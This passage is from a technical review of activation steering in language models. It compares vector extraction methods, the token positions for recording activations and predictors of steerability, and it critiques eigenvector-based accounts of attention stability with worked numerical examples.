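Im and Li compared extraction methods on the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model, steering at layer 13 and choosing the best strength for each method on separate validation questions. The table gives the average probability, in percent, of the answer showing the behaviour:

| Behaviour | Difference of means | Principal component of differences | Linear classifier |
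|---|---|---|---|
| Coordination with other AIs | 68.9 | 46.7 | 41.7 |
| Corrigibility | 85.7 | 64.3 | 79.5 |
| One-boxing (a choice in a decision-theory puzzle) | 65.1 | 50.8 | 54.0 |
| Refusal | 87.5 | 64.5 | 79.2 |
| Self-awareness | 64.9 | 36.2 | 40.3 |
| Survival instinct | 61.7 | 54.5 | 43.1 |
| Wealth seeking | 63.8 | 53.7 | 55.8 |

The difference of means performed best on all seven behaviours. Im and Li label the middle column as Zou's method, but the version they describe takes every difference in the same order and doesn't reverse any signs. They also say its result is undefined when all the differences are identical, which is true only if the differences are centred first. The four-pair example therefore predicts this version's poor scores, and they aren't evidence against the procedure that Zou and colleagues describe. In a plot for corrigibility, the positive and negative examples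 differed along a direction nearly perpendicular to the principal component, which fits this reading.

The classifier found a direction similar to the difference of means, but its vector was much shorter, which partly explains its lower scores. When GPT-4 graded answers to open-ended questions from 1 to 10, the classifier did better on three of the seven behaviours. For corrigibility, switching from subtracting to adding the classifier's vector raised the grade by 7.58 points, compared with 2.28 for the difference of means. So the difference of means is a good default, but not always the best method.

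On test questions where the model already favoured the answer showing the behaviour, adding the difference of means lowered that answer's probability for every behaviour, by 7 to 53 percentage points. The classifier's vector raised it slightly. Since the overall scores were still high, Im and Li conclude that the difference of means must have helped a lot on the remaining questions. This is consistent with their definition of the best vector as one that moves negative examples to where the positive ones are, which ignores what happens to examples already there.

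*Who Moved My Z Boson?* (2026), a paper on steering a network that generates particle-physics data, raises a related objection. The difference of means uses only average responses, so large individual responses can cancel out. One alternative in the paper is the Fisher criterion, a classic statistical method for finding a direction along which the group means are far apart relative to the spread within the groups. It therefore gives less weight to directions in which activations vary a lot anyway. However, it limits only the spread of the examples that should stay unchanged, so they can still shift as a group.

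### Recording activations before or after the behaviour

Where activations are recorded may matter more than which extraction method is used. To make a model write about dogs, one could record activations from text that mentions dogs, or from the point where the model is about to mention one. Ye, Ran and colleagues (2026), in *Where Steering Signals Come From*, tested this on three chat models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. They tried to make the models mention things such as cats or coffee, adopt a style or emotion, refuse requests, or give readable but wrong answers. Another language model judged whether each reply was readable and showed the target behaviour.

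They kept the way of adding the vector the same and varied the text and tokens from which they took the activations. The text was a prompt asking for the behaviour, an answer showing it, or both. The table gives the success rate, averaged over models, tasks and extraction methods:

| Text | Last token only | Average over all tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt only | 0.476 | 0.333 |
| Prompt and answer | 0.248 | 0.426 |
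| Answer only | 0.216 | 0.198 |

Activations from answers alone worked worst, even though the answers showed the behaviour. The last token of the prompt worked best, after the model had read the instruction but before it had written anything. Ye and colleagues explain this by distinguishing what the model is about to do from what the text already contains. After the word "dog" has appeared, it may be easy to detect from the activations that the text mentions a dog, but that information doesn't necessarily make the model mention another one.

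They then wrote prompts that stop right before the behaviour. One prompt starts with a request for short sentences about dogs, gives some examples, and ends with a new question and the unfinished reply "During the week, I feel less stressed with my". The last token of these prompts was the best source for all three models.

Ye and colleagues also tested 16 tasks, such as giving the antonym of a word. Once the model has given the antonym, the text that follows need not continue the task. Vectors recorded before the answer worked far better than vectors from text that included the answer. However, the text with the answer also had no instruction or examples, and they averaged over its tokens instead of using the last one, so the presence of the answer may not explain the whole difference.

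Vectors from prompts with answers had worked fairly well when averaged over all tokens, perhaps because a model partway through an emoji-filled reply is also about to write more emojis. Ye and colleagues got more direct evidence by removing the component of these vectors that lay along the direction they had found just before the behaviour. Success rates fell by 8 to 22 percentage points, for example from 0.521 to 0.305 in Gemma 2. So the answer-based vectors worked partly because they contained information about what comes next.

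The last token before the behaviour still contains a large common part. It reflects the final question and the unfinished reply, which would be there without any request for dogs. In Gemma 2 and Qwen2.5, activations from the full prompt had cosine similarities of about 0.8 with activations from this ending alone. Ye and colleagues therefore ran the model on the ending by itself and subtracted the result:

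h(full prompt) − h(ending only)

They call this tail subtraction. Averaging these differences gave the following success rates, compared with averaging the activations themselves and with subtracting activations from ordinary negative examples:

| Model | No subtraction | Negative examples subtracted | Ending subtracted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.288 | 0.601 | 0.863 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.168 | 0.348 | 0.546 |
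| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.406 | 0.584 | 0.725 |

The results are what we would expect if a large common part were hiding the concept. They also suggest that the extraction method matters less once the common part is removed. In Gemma 2, without subtraction, principal component analysis beat plain averaging by 0.613 to 0.288. With tail subtraction, the two methods were level at 0.862 and 0.863.

The main comparison seems to contradict Im and Li. Its best extraction method was the first principal component of centred differences, which returns the nuisance in the four-pair example. The method may have worked because the concept's shift was stronger in some pairs than in others. With the differences (1, 0.5), (3, −0.5), (1, −0.5) and (3, 0.5), the concept still varies after subtracting the mean, and centred analysis correctly returns the first axis. Whether centring does harm would then depend on the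 data. Ye and colleagues don't test this.

The success rates are also somewhat optimistic, because they are the best over many combinations of layers and strengths. When Ye and colleagues chose these settings on separate questions, the last token of the prompt still worked better than the answers alone. But Braun and colleagues compared seven prompt types, some with activations recorded before the answer and others at the answer letter, and neither position had a clear advantage. Their answers were single letters and their model was older, so recording before the behaviour may matter mainly for longer, open-ended replies.

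### How often steering goes the wrong way

Steering can work on average but fail on many individual questions. Braun and colleagues tested Llama 2 7B Chat, using 250 training questions and 500 test questions per behaviour. For each test question, they measured how much steering changed the logit of the answer showing the behaviour minus the logit of the other answer. All seven prompt types had a positive effect on average, but the effect was in the wrong direction on about a third of the questions. That share ranged from 3% to 50% depending on the behaviour, and at 50% the vector is as likely to hurt as to help on a given question.

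Tan and colleagues had reported in 2024 that steering on these datasets was unreliable and that success depended mainly on the dataset. The results for the seven prompt types support this, because a behaviour that was hard to steer with one type of prompt tended to be hard to steer with the others.

Braun and colleagues looked at two properties of the training activations to find out what distinguishes the datasets. The first is agreement, the average cosine similarity between the individual differences h⁺ − h⁻ and the steering vector. The second is separation, which compares the gap between the positive and negative groups along the steering vector with the spread within each group. Higher agreement and better separation were both associated with larger steering effects and fewer reversals. The two groups formed tight, separate clusters for the behaviours that were easiest to steer, but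 overlapped for the hardest ones, where some of the differences were also perpendicular to the steering vector.

Agreement can be low because the model barely encodes the concept at that layer, in which case d is short compared with everything else and adding the vector does little. Low agreement can also mean that the concept's shift varies with context, which would explain the reversals. Suppose the behaviour corresponds to a shift of (2, 1) in two thirds of contexts and (−2, 1) in the rest. The difference of means is then (0.67, 1), and its dot product is 2.33 with the first shift but −0.33 with the second. If the model's answer in each context depends on the component along that context's own shift, steering moves a third of the answers the wrong way. The shifts can even cancel completely, as they do for the step from one weekday to the next.

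More data wouldn't solve this problem. The vectors from 200 or more examples were already almost identical, so random error in estimating them can't explain most of the failures. Braun concludes in the thesis that adding a constant vector is too simple an operation for behaviours the model encodes non-linearly.

### How well geometry predicts success

Bhattarai and Alhanai tested such predictors more broadly, on 38 datasets about personas, truthfulness and safety and on six newer models from the Qwen 3, Gemma 3 and Llama 3 families. They built vectors from half of each dataset and tested them on the other half. Their measure of success, steerability, is the slope of a line that relates steering strength to the average difference between the two answers' logits. Their best predictor is a signal-to-noise ratio:

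SNR = ‖v‖² / (total variance of h⁺ + total variance of h⁻)

Here v is the difference of means. Across all models, datasets and layers, this ratio had a correlation of 0.76 with steerability, so it accounts for a little under 60% of the variation. In individual models the correlation ranged from 0.69 to 0.82. Agreement predicted steerability almost as well, with correlations from 0.63 to 0.82. The relationship held when Bhattarai and Alhanai controlled for differences between datasets or between layers, with a correlation of 0.74 in each case. When they used ranks instead of values, controlling for datasets reduced the correlation to 0.56. A more elaborate measure, based on how many dimensions the differences occupy, predicted steerability poorly.

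Part of the correlation may follow from how the quantities are defined. A steering strength of 1 adds the whole vector v, so a longer v moves activations further and should produce a steeper slope. A longer v also raises the signal-to-noise ratio, which has ‖v‖² in the numerator. On the persona datasets, Bhattarai and Alhanai found that the full ratio predicted steerability better than ‖v‖² or the variance alone in all but one model. Agreement is defined independently of vector length, yet its correlations with steerability are similar, which also suggests that length isn't the whole explanation.

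They then asked why separation predicts successful steering. Nobody knows the true direction of a concept in a real model, so they generated artificial activations as the sum of a known concept direction and 20 to 120 other features with random strengths. Across 6,000 such datasets, the signal-to-noise ratio had a rank correlation of 0.91 with the cosine similarity between the difference of means and the true direction. It had only a weak relationship with the number of other active features, and none with how similar the feature directions were to one another. This suggests that good separation predicts successful steering because it indicates that the difference of means is close to the concept's true direction.

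But the artificial data contained no nuisance that varied with the concept. The other features had the same distribution in the positive and negative examples, so their differences averaged out. A correlated nuisance would make the predictors misleading. In the earlier example, where d had length 1 and the random remainder length 3, the expected agreement with many pairs is 0.32. Adding a perpendicular nuisance shift of length 2 to every pair raises the agreement to 0.60 but lowers the similarity between the difference of means and d from nearly 1 to 0.45. The dataset would score better on the predictors, although its vector now mostly represents the nuisance. High agreement is therefore a good sign that a vector will have a consistent effect, but checking whether the effect comes from the intended concept requires testing the vector on inputs where the concept and the nuisance no longer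 vary together.

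## The claim that a principal eigenvector keeps activations stable

The explanations so far treat each activation separately. Attention mixes the tokens' activations at every layer, which over dozens of layers might erase a concept or dilute a steering vector. In *Why Representation Engineering Works*, Tian, Lyu and colleagues (2025) argue that activations stay stable because of an eigenvector that every attention matrix has. They apply the argument to both language models and vision-language models. Most of its steps fail, but the equation behind the first step explains something about steering.

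### The argument

An eigenvector of a matrix A is a nonzero vector u that A multiplies by a single number λ, called its eigenvalue, so Au = λu. For example, the matrix with rows (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.4) turns (0, 1) into (0, 0.4), so (0, 1) is an eigenvector with eigenvalue 0.4. It also leaves (1, 1) unchanged, so (1, 1) is an eigenvector with eigenvalue 1. For a prompt of n tokens, the attention matrix is n × n, so its eigenvectors have one entry per token.

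Tian and colleagues start from the fact that each row of the attention matrix consists of non-negative weights that sum to 1. Each entry of Au is therefore a weighted average of the entries of u, and an average can't be larger than the largest number that goes into it. So no eigenvalue can exceed 1 in size. (They reach the same limit through Gershgorin's theorem, which bounds a matrix's eigenvalues using its row sums.) The vector **1** = (1, 1, …, 1) reaches the limit, because any weighted average of ones is one:

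A**1** = **1**

The largest eigenvalue is therefore 1, and its eigenvector, u₁, is the principal eigenvector. Next, Tian and colleagues split the attention matrix into one term per eigenvector, taking the eigenvectors to be perpendicular and of length 1:

A = u₁u₁ᵀ + λ₂u₂u₂ᵀ + … + λₙuₙuₙᵀ

Multiplying by V, which contains each token's activation after a linear transformation, splits the attention output in the same way. All the eigenvalues after the first are smaller than 1 in absolute value, so each further round of attention shrinks their terms. With λ₂ = 0.5, ten rounds leave about a thousandth of the second term. The first term remains. Tian and colleagues call it the "backbone" and argue that it keeps activations from drifting at random.

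But a backbone that never changes can't account for the difference between honesty and dishonesty, so Tian and colleagues attribute differences between concepts to the other eigenvectors. They found that the spectral gap, λ₁ − λ₂, shrinks in deeper layers, and they interpret this as a growing contribution from those eigenvectors. On their account, subtracting the activations for two contrasting prompts removes the backbone and leaves the concept. If this were right, it would explain why contrastive pairs work and why concepts are often clearest in the middle and later layers.

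### The steps on a three-token example

A prompt of three tokens is enough to check the argument. Token 1 can attend only to itself, token 2 to the first two tokens, and token 3 to all three:

| | Weight on token 1 | Weight on token 2 | Weight on token 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Token 2 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0 |
| Token 3 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.5 |

If the activations are (2, 0), (0, 4) and (6, 2) and we leave out the linear transformation, one round of attention gives (2, 0), (1.2, 1.6) and (3.6, 1.8).

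The first step of the argument holds, since the rows sum to 1 and (1, 1, 1) is an eigenvector with eigenvalue 1. The second step doesn't. A sum of terms like λuuᵀ is always a symmetric matrix, and this one isn't symmetric: token 3 puts a weight of 0.3 on token 1, while token 1 puts no weight on token 3. The other two eigenvectors are (0, 0, 1) and (0, 1, −2), and no two of the three are perpendicular. The correct decomposition also has three terms, but each needs two different vectors. One determines which combination of the tokens' activations the term takes in, and the other determines how much of the result it passes to each token:

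| Eigenvalue | Combination it takes in | Share it passes to each token |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0, 0) | (1, 1, 1) |
| 0.5 | (−3, 2, 1) | (0, 0, 1) |
| 0.4 | (−1, 1, 0) | (0, 1, −2) |

The first term gives every token a copy of token 1's activation, (2, 0), whereas in the decomposition that Tian and colleagues use, it would give every token the average of the three activations, (2.67, 2). In the single-author preprint *Transient Reserves, Sink Dampers, and the Failure of Eigenvalue Reasoning*, Li (2026) points out that this first row of the table is the same for every causal attention matrix (one in which tokens can't attend to later ones), trained or random. The backbone therefore comes from the mask, not from training.

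In a vision encoder, every image patch can usually attend to every other, so the first term can draw on all the patches. The attention matrix still isn't symmetric in general, because the softmax normalises each row separately. It is symmetric when every token attends equally to all the others, and in that case attention does return the overall average. *Spectral Degeneration of Self-Attention under Isotropic Score Geometry* (Li and Yao, 2026) uses this case as a baseline.

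Now consider the decay of the other terms. If the same attention matrix acts repeatedly, token 3 ends up with the following weights on the original activations:

| Rounds | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.300 | 0.200 | 0.500 |
| 2 | 0.570 | 0.180 | 0.250 |
| 5 | 0.927 | 0.042 | 0.031 |
| 10 | 0.997 | 0.002 | 0.001 |

The other terms do decay here, but this makes every token a copy of token 1. In many models, the first token is a special marker that starts every text, so if the other terms vanished, the model would lose everything the user wrote, including any concept in it. Activations would be stable only in the sense that they no longer depended on the prompt.

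The principal eigenvector also doesn't pick out a direction in activation space, because it has one entry for each token in the prompt, while a concept direction has as many entries as an activation. After many rounds all three activations are close to (2, 0), and the eigenvector (1, 1, 1) indicates only that they are the same. If token 1 had started at (0, 7), all three would end up close to (0, 7), but the eigenvector would still be (1, 1, 1). It therefore can't explain why a concept keeps its direction. A follow-up, *Spectral Principal Paths* (2025), tries to bound how far directions drift across layers.

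### What the spectral gap measures

A causal attention matrix has only zeros above its diagonal, so its eigenvalues are the diagonal entries, which are each token's attention weight on itself. Li notes this, as do Li and Yao. The first token's weight on itself is always 1, so the spectral gap equals 1 minus the largest such weight among the remaining tokens. In the example, token 3 has the largest, at 0.5, so the gap is also 0.5.

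If token 3's row were (0.05, 0.05, 0.9) instead, the gap would fall to 0.1, only because token 3 receives less from the other tokens. The gap can also be at its largest when attention is most selective. Some attention heads copy the previous token, which here would give the rows (1, 0, 0), (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0). The eigenvalues would be 1, 0 and 0, so the gap would be 1, even though tokens 2 and 3 receive different information.

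The gap also depends on the attention mask. If each token attends equally to every token a causal mask allows, the diagonal entries are 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on, and the gap is 0.5 however long the text is. Without a mask, uniform attention has a gap of 1. The gap in a vision encoder therefore isn't directly comparable with the gap in the language model that receives its image tokens.

In a causal model, then, a shrinking gap means that some token after the first attends more to itself in deeper layers. Tian and colleagues suggest that the gap shrinks because attention becomes sparser, with each token concentrating on a few others. But sparser attention can shrink the gap if tokens concentrate on themselves, or widen it if they concentrate on other tokens. Neither change indicates how well the model distinguishes honesty from dishonesty.

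Their account of contrastive pairs is correct in one narrow sense. If two prompts start with the same token, that token's activation is the same in both, because it can't depend on later tokens. The term with eigenvalue 1 depends only on that token, so for a given attention matrix it cancels when we subtract one prompt's activations from the other's. But it cancels however the prompts differ, including in topic, length or wording, so the cancellation doesn't explain why the remainder should represent the concept rather than one of these other differences.

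### The measurements on a vision-language model

Tian and colleagues tested their account on Idefics2-8B, an open vision-language model with 8 billion parameters, using COCO, a collection of more than 330,000 captioned photographs. Besides the shrinking gap, they report that the cosine similarity between the principal eigenvector and the attention output was above 0.98 in all layers and above 0.99 in the deeper ones. Activations in adjacent layers also became more similar with depth. They also read honesty and fairness from the same model's activations.

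The first measurement gives less support for a backbone than it appears to, because the principal eigenvector is the all-ones vector **1** for every layer and every prompt. Comparing the attention output with it therefore shows only how similar the output is from token to token. The eigenvector also has one entry per token, while the attention output has thousands per token. Tian and colleagues don't explain how they reduced one to the size of the other, so it is unclear exactly what they compared.

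One possibility is to replace each token's output by a single number, such as its length. The cosine similarity between such a list and **1** is

1 / √(1 + (s/m)²)

where m is the mean of the list, assumed positive, and s its standard deviation. For lengths of 10, 12 and 8, this is 0.987. Any list of positive numbers scores above 0.98 if its standard deviation is less than about 20% of its mean. The lengths of the attention outputs could easily vary this little in a model that had never learned what honesty is.

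A baseline would help settle this, but Tian and colleagues give none. They could have made the same comparison before attention mixed the tokens, or after shuffling the attention weights. If the score was already 0.98 before attention, attention didn't produce the alignment. There is reason to suspect this from *On the Role of Attention Masks and LayerNorm in Transformers* (Wu, Ajorlou and colleagues, 2024), which ran 3,000 Wikipedia excerpts through four older language models, including BERT and GPT-2. In all four, the activations of different tokens gradually became concentrated in a narrow region of activation space.

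The two spectral results also fit together poorly. On the backbone account, a smaller gap should let more of the other eigenvectors through, making the attention output less like the principal eigenvector. Yet the reported alignment is highest in the deeper layers, where the gap is smallest. Both results could hold if the activations are already more alike when they enter those layers, but that similarity would then need an explanation other than the backbone.

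The residual stream is a simpler possible explanation for the growing similarity between adjacent layers. Each layer adds its output to an activation whose length tends to grow with depth. If the activation has length 10 and a layer adds a perpendicular vector of length 2, the cosine similarity between the activations before and after is 0.981. If the activation has grown to length 20, the same addition gives a similarity of 0.995. Tian and colleagues treat the attention output as the layer's whole activation, so their derivation leaves out this effect.

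### Repeated attention in real networks

The three-token example used the same attention matrix at every step. A real model computes a new one at each layer, but this alone doesn't prevent the drift towards the first token. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025) prove in *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers* that with attention alone and bounded weights, the combined weight on the first token approaches 1 exponentially with depth, even if the matrices differ. A softmax gives a nonzero weight to every token it is allowed to use. Every later token therefore receives some information from the first token at each layer, both directly and through the tokens in between, while the first token receives none from later tokens.

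The bias appears with only two layers. *Lost in the Middle at Birth* (2026) derives how much each position influences the last token when every token averages equally over everything before it. With one layer, all positions in a long text have equal influence, but with two, a token a tenth of the way through has about 22 times as much influence as one nine tenths of the way through.

Wu, Wang and colleagues also prove that restricting attention to a window of recent tokens slows the drift but doesn't change where it ends. With a prefix mask, which lets all later tokens attend to a block of tokens at the start, the weight concentrates on that block instead. If a vision-language model treated its image tokens as such a prefix, pure attention would gradually replace the text tokens with a mixture of image tokens.

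Pure attention can also collapse much faster than we would expect from the eigenvalues. *Attention is not all you need* (Dong, Cordonnier and Loukas, 2021) studies how far the activations are from being identical for all tokens, in networks where tokens can attend in both directions. When activations are nearly identical, so are the attention scores. The rows of the attention matrix then become almost the same, and mixing the tokens removes nearly all of the remaining difference. If the differences are small enough, each layer roughly cubes them. Ignoring constants, a difference of 0.1 becomes 0.001 after one layer and a billionth after two. This is called rank collapse, because a matrix whose rows are all identical has rank one.

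Residual connections are the main reason why this doesn't happen in working models. With two layers and one head per layer, and leaving out the MLPs, the output is

X + A₁XW₁ + A₂XW₂ + A₂A₁XW₁W₂

where X contains the input activations, A₁ and A₂ are the attention matrices, and W₁ and W₂ are the weights that transform the activations. The first term involves no mixing at all, and only the last involves two rounds. A deep network has many such terms. Dong and colleagues trained small transformers on three tasks, including sorting letters, and then tested terms of different lengths separately. Terms that pass through a single attention head gave accuracies of above 0.6 to above 0.8, depending on the task, while longer ones did little better than guessing. They also removed the residual connections from BERT and two similar models, and the activations of different tokens quickly became almost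 identical.

In the three-token example, averaging each token's activation with its attention output imitates a residual connection. This changes the eigenvalues from 1, 0.5 and 0.4 to 1, 0.75 and 0.7. After five rounds, token 3 keeps a weight of 0.24 on its own original activation instead of 0.03. *A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers* (2026) models residual connections in the same way and finds the same opposing effects. Depth shifts weight towards early tokens, while a stronger residual connection shifts it back towards recent ones.

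MLPs can also slow the collapse, because they are nonlinear and can push similar activations apart. Dong and colleagues concluded that normalisation plays no role, but Wu, Ajorlou and colleagues found a counterexample with two tokens, in which token 2 attends equally to itself and to token 1. Attention is followed by a linear transformation that turns (x, y) into (x, 2x + y), and then by rescaling to length 1. If token 1 is at (0, 1), it stays there. If token 2 is at (−0.5, −0.866), its average with token 1 is (−0.25, 0.067), which the transformation turns into (−0.25, −0.433). Rescaling returns it to (−0.5, −0.866). Token 2 therefore keeps mixing with token 1 but never merges with it, and a range of starting points leads to this state.

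Activations in trained networks seem to collapse only partly. In the four models that Wu, Ajorlou and colleagues examined, the activations crowded together but kept full rank, so the tokens remained distinguishable. *On the Role of Hidden States of Modern Hopfield Network in Transformer* (2025) reports a partial collapse in GPT-2 Medium and in vision transformers, where many but not all tokens point in the same direction. Some of this similarity exists before training. *Why Post-Norm Transformers Collapse* (2026) finds that in a newly initialised network with causal attention, every attention layer makes tokens more alike, and MLPs counteract this only slightly.

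Li tested whether eigenvalues predict how long differences between tokens last. Li averaged each layer's attention matrices over its heads, multiplied the averages across layers, and removed the part that copies the first token. In GPT-2, what remained after 12 layers had a size of 5.1 × 10⁻⁴, while the eigenvalues predicted 1.8 × 10⁻¹¹. In Llama 3 8B, after 32 layers, the prediction was too small by a factor of about 10¹¹. When Li shuffled the weights within each row of GPT-2's attention matrices, the prediction was off by a factor of only about five, so the large error depends on patterns the model has learned.

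Heads that copy the previous token show how such errors can arise. In a text of 128 tokens, the last token receives the first token's information only after 127 rounds, even though the eigenvalues of such a head, one 1 and 127 zeros, suggest that everything except a copy of the first token disappears at once. For matrices that aren't symmetric, eigenvalues describe what happens after very many rounds, but a model has only a few dozen layers. When Li averaged each layer's attention matrix with an unmixed copy of the input, as in the three-token example, the remainder in GPT-2 was 0.41, so the differences between tokens largely survived. These calculations describe only part of the network, since they leave out the MLPs and the transformation W, but they contradict the claim that in trained models, components outside the principal one fade at the rate their eigenvalues predict.

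### What the eigenvector explains about steering

The equation A**1** = **1** has a more useful consequence, which Tian and colleagues don't draw. Let H be the matrix of activations, with one row per token. Adding the steering vector v with strength α at every token changes H to H + α**1**vᵀ, since **1**vᵀ is a matrix with v in every row. If the attention weights stay fixed, a head's output becomes

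A(H + α**1**vᵀ)W = AHW + α(A**1**)vᵀW = AHW + α**1**vᵀW

The first term is the output without steering. The second is the same vector, αvᵀW, at every token. Mixing the tokens doesn't dilute the shift, because a weighted average of activations that have all moved by αv has also moved by αv.

In the three-token example, adding (1, 1) to every activation gives (3, 1), (1, 5) and (7, 3). Token 3's output is now 0.3 × (3, 1) + 0.2 × (1, 5) + 0.5 × (7, 3) = (4.6, 2.8). Without steering it was (3.6, 1.8), so steering moved it by exactly (1, 1).

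Dong and colleagues apply the same fact to bias terms, the constant vectors that some models add at every token. They prove that in a network of attention layers and residual connections, the biases together add one constant vector to every token's output. A steering vector added at every token is mathematically a bias, so with fixed attention weights it behaves the same way. After a layer with several heads and a residual connection, the shift is αvᵀ(I + ΣW), where I is the identity matrix and the sum runs over the heads. This shift is the same at every token, so the calculation applies again at the next layer.

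The shift α**1**vᵀ is a multiple of **1** in every coordinate of activation space, so it lies entirely in the principal component over tokens. A concept that affects every token equally, as an added steering vector does, therefore belongs to the principal component, whereas Tian and colleagues assign concept differences to the other components. The eigenvector accounts for how the shift is spread over the tokens, and v determines which concept the shift affects.

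The result also doesn't show that the shift keeps its direction. W can rotate, shrink or remove the steering vector, and the MLP can respond differently to the same shift at different tokens. The equation shows only that averaging over tokens doesn't weaken the vector.

### Where the result is only approximate

The attention weights don't really stay fixed, because the model computes them from the activations. In a simple version without position information, the score for token i attending to token j is hᵢᵀMhⱼ, where M is a matrix of weights. Adding αv to both activations gives

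hᵢᵀMhⱼ + αhᵢᵀMv + αvᵀMhⱼ + α²vᵀMv

The second and fourth terms are the same for every j, so they add the same amount to all the scores in a row and don't change the softmax. Only αvᵀMhⱼ changes the weights. It raises or lowers token j's score by the same amount for every token that attends to it. In the three-token example, if this term were 1 for token 2 and 0 for the others, token 3's weight on token 2 would rise from 0.20 to 0.40. The shift αvᵀW would still be added in full, because the new weights also sum to 1. But the unsteered part of token 3's output would change, since it would include more of token 2.

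Many current models encode position by rotating the vectors used to compute the attention scores. The angle depends on the token's position, so the score depends on the distance between tokens i and j. The second and fourth terms therefore vary with j and no longer cancel exactly. Researchers can measure the total effect by freezing the attention weights while they steer.

Normalisation causes a further deviation because it rescales the shift along with the activation. If one activation is twice as long as another, the same steering vector has about half as much effect on it after rescaling. The difference can be extreme at the first token. Li describes a few entries of the residual stream that are thousands of times larger than typical. Their growth at the first token coincides with, or comes shortly before, a sharp rise in the attention that token receives. In Llama 3 8B, the first token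 received 67.5% of the attention on average. If rescaling makes the steering vector negligible there, only about a third of the shift reaches the average head's output, although each token's own residual stream still contains the full vector.

Where the vector is added matters for a similar reason. If it is added only at some tokens, each token's attention output shifts in proportion to the weight that token puts on them. Adding the vector only at tokens 2 and 3 of the example moves token 3's attention output by 0.7αv, and adding it only at token 3 moves that output by 0.5αv. Panickssery and colleagues add their vectors only after the user's prompt, so early in a reply there are few steered tokens to attend to besides the current one. The attention output can carry more of the shift as the reply gets longer.

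The derivation requires only that each row of attention weights sums to 1, so it applies to image tokens as well as text, and to vision encoders as well as language models. If a vision-language model puts image and text tokens in one sequence, adding the vector to all of them shifts every attention output by the full αvᵀW, apart from the effects of rescaling. If only the text tokens are steered, a word that puts 40% of its attention on the image gets 60% of that shift. Some models instead bring in the image through separate attention layers, which average over image features alone. Steering the text adds nothing directly to the output of those layers, although it can still change which parts of the image the text attends to.

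## Whether concept directions persist from layer to layer

Each layer adds new terms to the residual stream and may encode a concept differently from the layer before. "Stability" across layers can mean three things. A token's whole activation may stay similar from layer to layer. The concept direction, which researchers extract separately at each layer, may keep pointing the same way. Or a steering vector extracted at one layer may still work when added at another. Any of these can hold without the others. For example, an activation can barely change while the small part of it that encodes honesty changes direction completely.

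### Why activations in neighbouring layers look alike

In *Why Representation Engineering Works*, Tian and colleagues cite the high similarity between activations in adjacent layers as a sign of stability. But small changes between layers can add up to a large one. If each layer adds a vector one fifth as long as the current activation and perpendicular to both the starting activation and every vector added since, adjacent layers have a cosine similarity of 0.98. The activation also grows by 2% per layer, so after 30 layers it is 1.8 times its original length, and its similarity with the starting activation is 1/1.8, or 0.56.

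The drift can also be much faster. If adjacent layers had a cosine similarity of 0.98 and every layer rotated the activation in the same direction within one plane, the activation would be perpendicular to its starting point after eight layers. Measuring how far activations drift therefore requires comparing distant layers directly.

A large component common to all activations also raises the similarity. Suppose every activation contains the same vector of length 3, plus a perpendicular part of length 1 that depends on the prompt. If a later layer kept the common vector but replaced the other part with something unrelated, the similarity between the two layers would be 0.9, even though everything specific to the prompt had changed.

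Real activations occupy a narrow region of activation space, a property called anisotropy. Ye and colleagues found similarities of about 0.8 between full prompts and their endings alone, which gives an idea of how strong the anisotropy is. The few very large entries that Li describes can have the same effect. If one entry out of 4,096 has size 1,000 and the rest have size 1, two activations that share only the large entry have a similarity of 0.996.

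Subtracting each layer's average activation over many varied prompts removes the common vector. In the example with lengths 3 and 1, this lowers the similarity from 0.9 to 0. A difference of means needs no such correction, because it already cancels the common vector. *Read-Best Is Not Steer-Best* (2026), a paper on steering emotions in models that process text, images and audio, also removes from each emotion direction the two directions along which the whole dataset varies most at that layer.

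Another useful baseline is the similarity expected by chance. For concept directions, this is the similarity between random vectors, which is near zero. For whole activations, it is the similarity between activations from unrelated prompts. If that is also 0.9, a similarity of 0.9 between two layers is not evidence that anything specific to the prompt has persisted.

### The spectral principal path theory

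Tian and colleagues' second paper, *Convergence of Spectral Principal Paths*, studies concept directions rather than whole activations. It starts from the input-space linearity hypothesis, that a concept already has a direction in the raw input. The hypothesis treats each input as a sum of some amount of this direction, irrelevant directions and noise, so changing only the concept moves the input along the concept's direction. On this view, the network amplifies existing concept directions until they stand out from the rest, rather than creating them.

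To describe the amplification, they treat the network as a chain of matrices, W₁ to W_L, with no nonlinear steps. The singular value decomposition splits any matrix into parts. Each part takes the input's component along one direction v, scales it by a factor σ, called a singular value, and outputs it along another direction u. Unlike the eigenvectors of the attention matrix, these directions have as many entries as an activation, so they could at least in principle represent concepts.

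A path through the network picks one such part in each layer. Its gain measures how strongly the input affects the concept score through that path:

G = (σ₁ × σ₂ × … × σ_L) × (u₁ᵀv₂ × u₂ᵀv₃ × …) × u_Lᵀλ

Here λ is the concept direction at the last layer. The middle bracket measures how well each layer's output direction matches the next layer's input direction. If two layers stretch by 3 and 2, the match between them is 0.9, and the match with λ is perfect, the gain is 3 × 2 × 0.9 × 1 = 5.4. The path with the largest gain is the spectral principal path.

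According to their theorem, if the hypothesis holds and the concept's path dominates all others, a flat boundary in the deep layers separates inputs with the concept from inputs without it. "Dominates" means that every other path's gain is smaller by a factor of at least ρ^L, where ρ is greater than 1 and L is the number of layers. With ρ = 2 and ten layers, every other path has less than a thousandth of the concept path's gain. In their proof, practically the whole activation in a deep enough network lies along a single direction, so inputs differ only in how far along it they are.

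This conclusion is too strong to describe a working model. If all activations lay on one line, a single number would describe each one, and the model couldn't represent honesty, gender and the topic of the conversation at once. Honesty and fairness also can't both have the dominant path unless they share a direction. And the theorem assumes that the network amplifies the concept more than anything else, which is much of what needs explaining.

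The proof also has two gaps. First, it treats inputs on a line as separable, which they may not be. Suppose that two inputs without the concept lie at 1 and 3, and that adding the concept moves them to 2 and 4. This satisfies the hypothesis, but no threshold separates 1 and 3 from 2 and 4. Second, the proof compares the concept's path with only one other path at a time, although the number of paths grows exponentially with depth. With two directions per layer and ρ = 1.5, ten layers have 1,023 other paths, each with up to 1/58 of the concept path's gain, so the condition allows their combined gain to be almost 18 times that of the concept's path.

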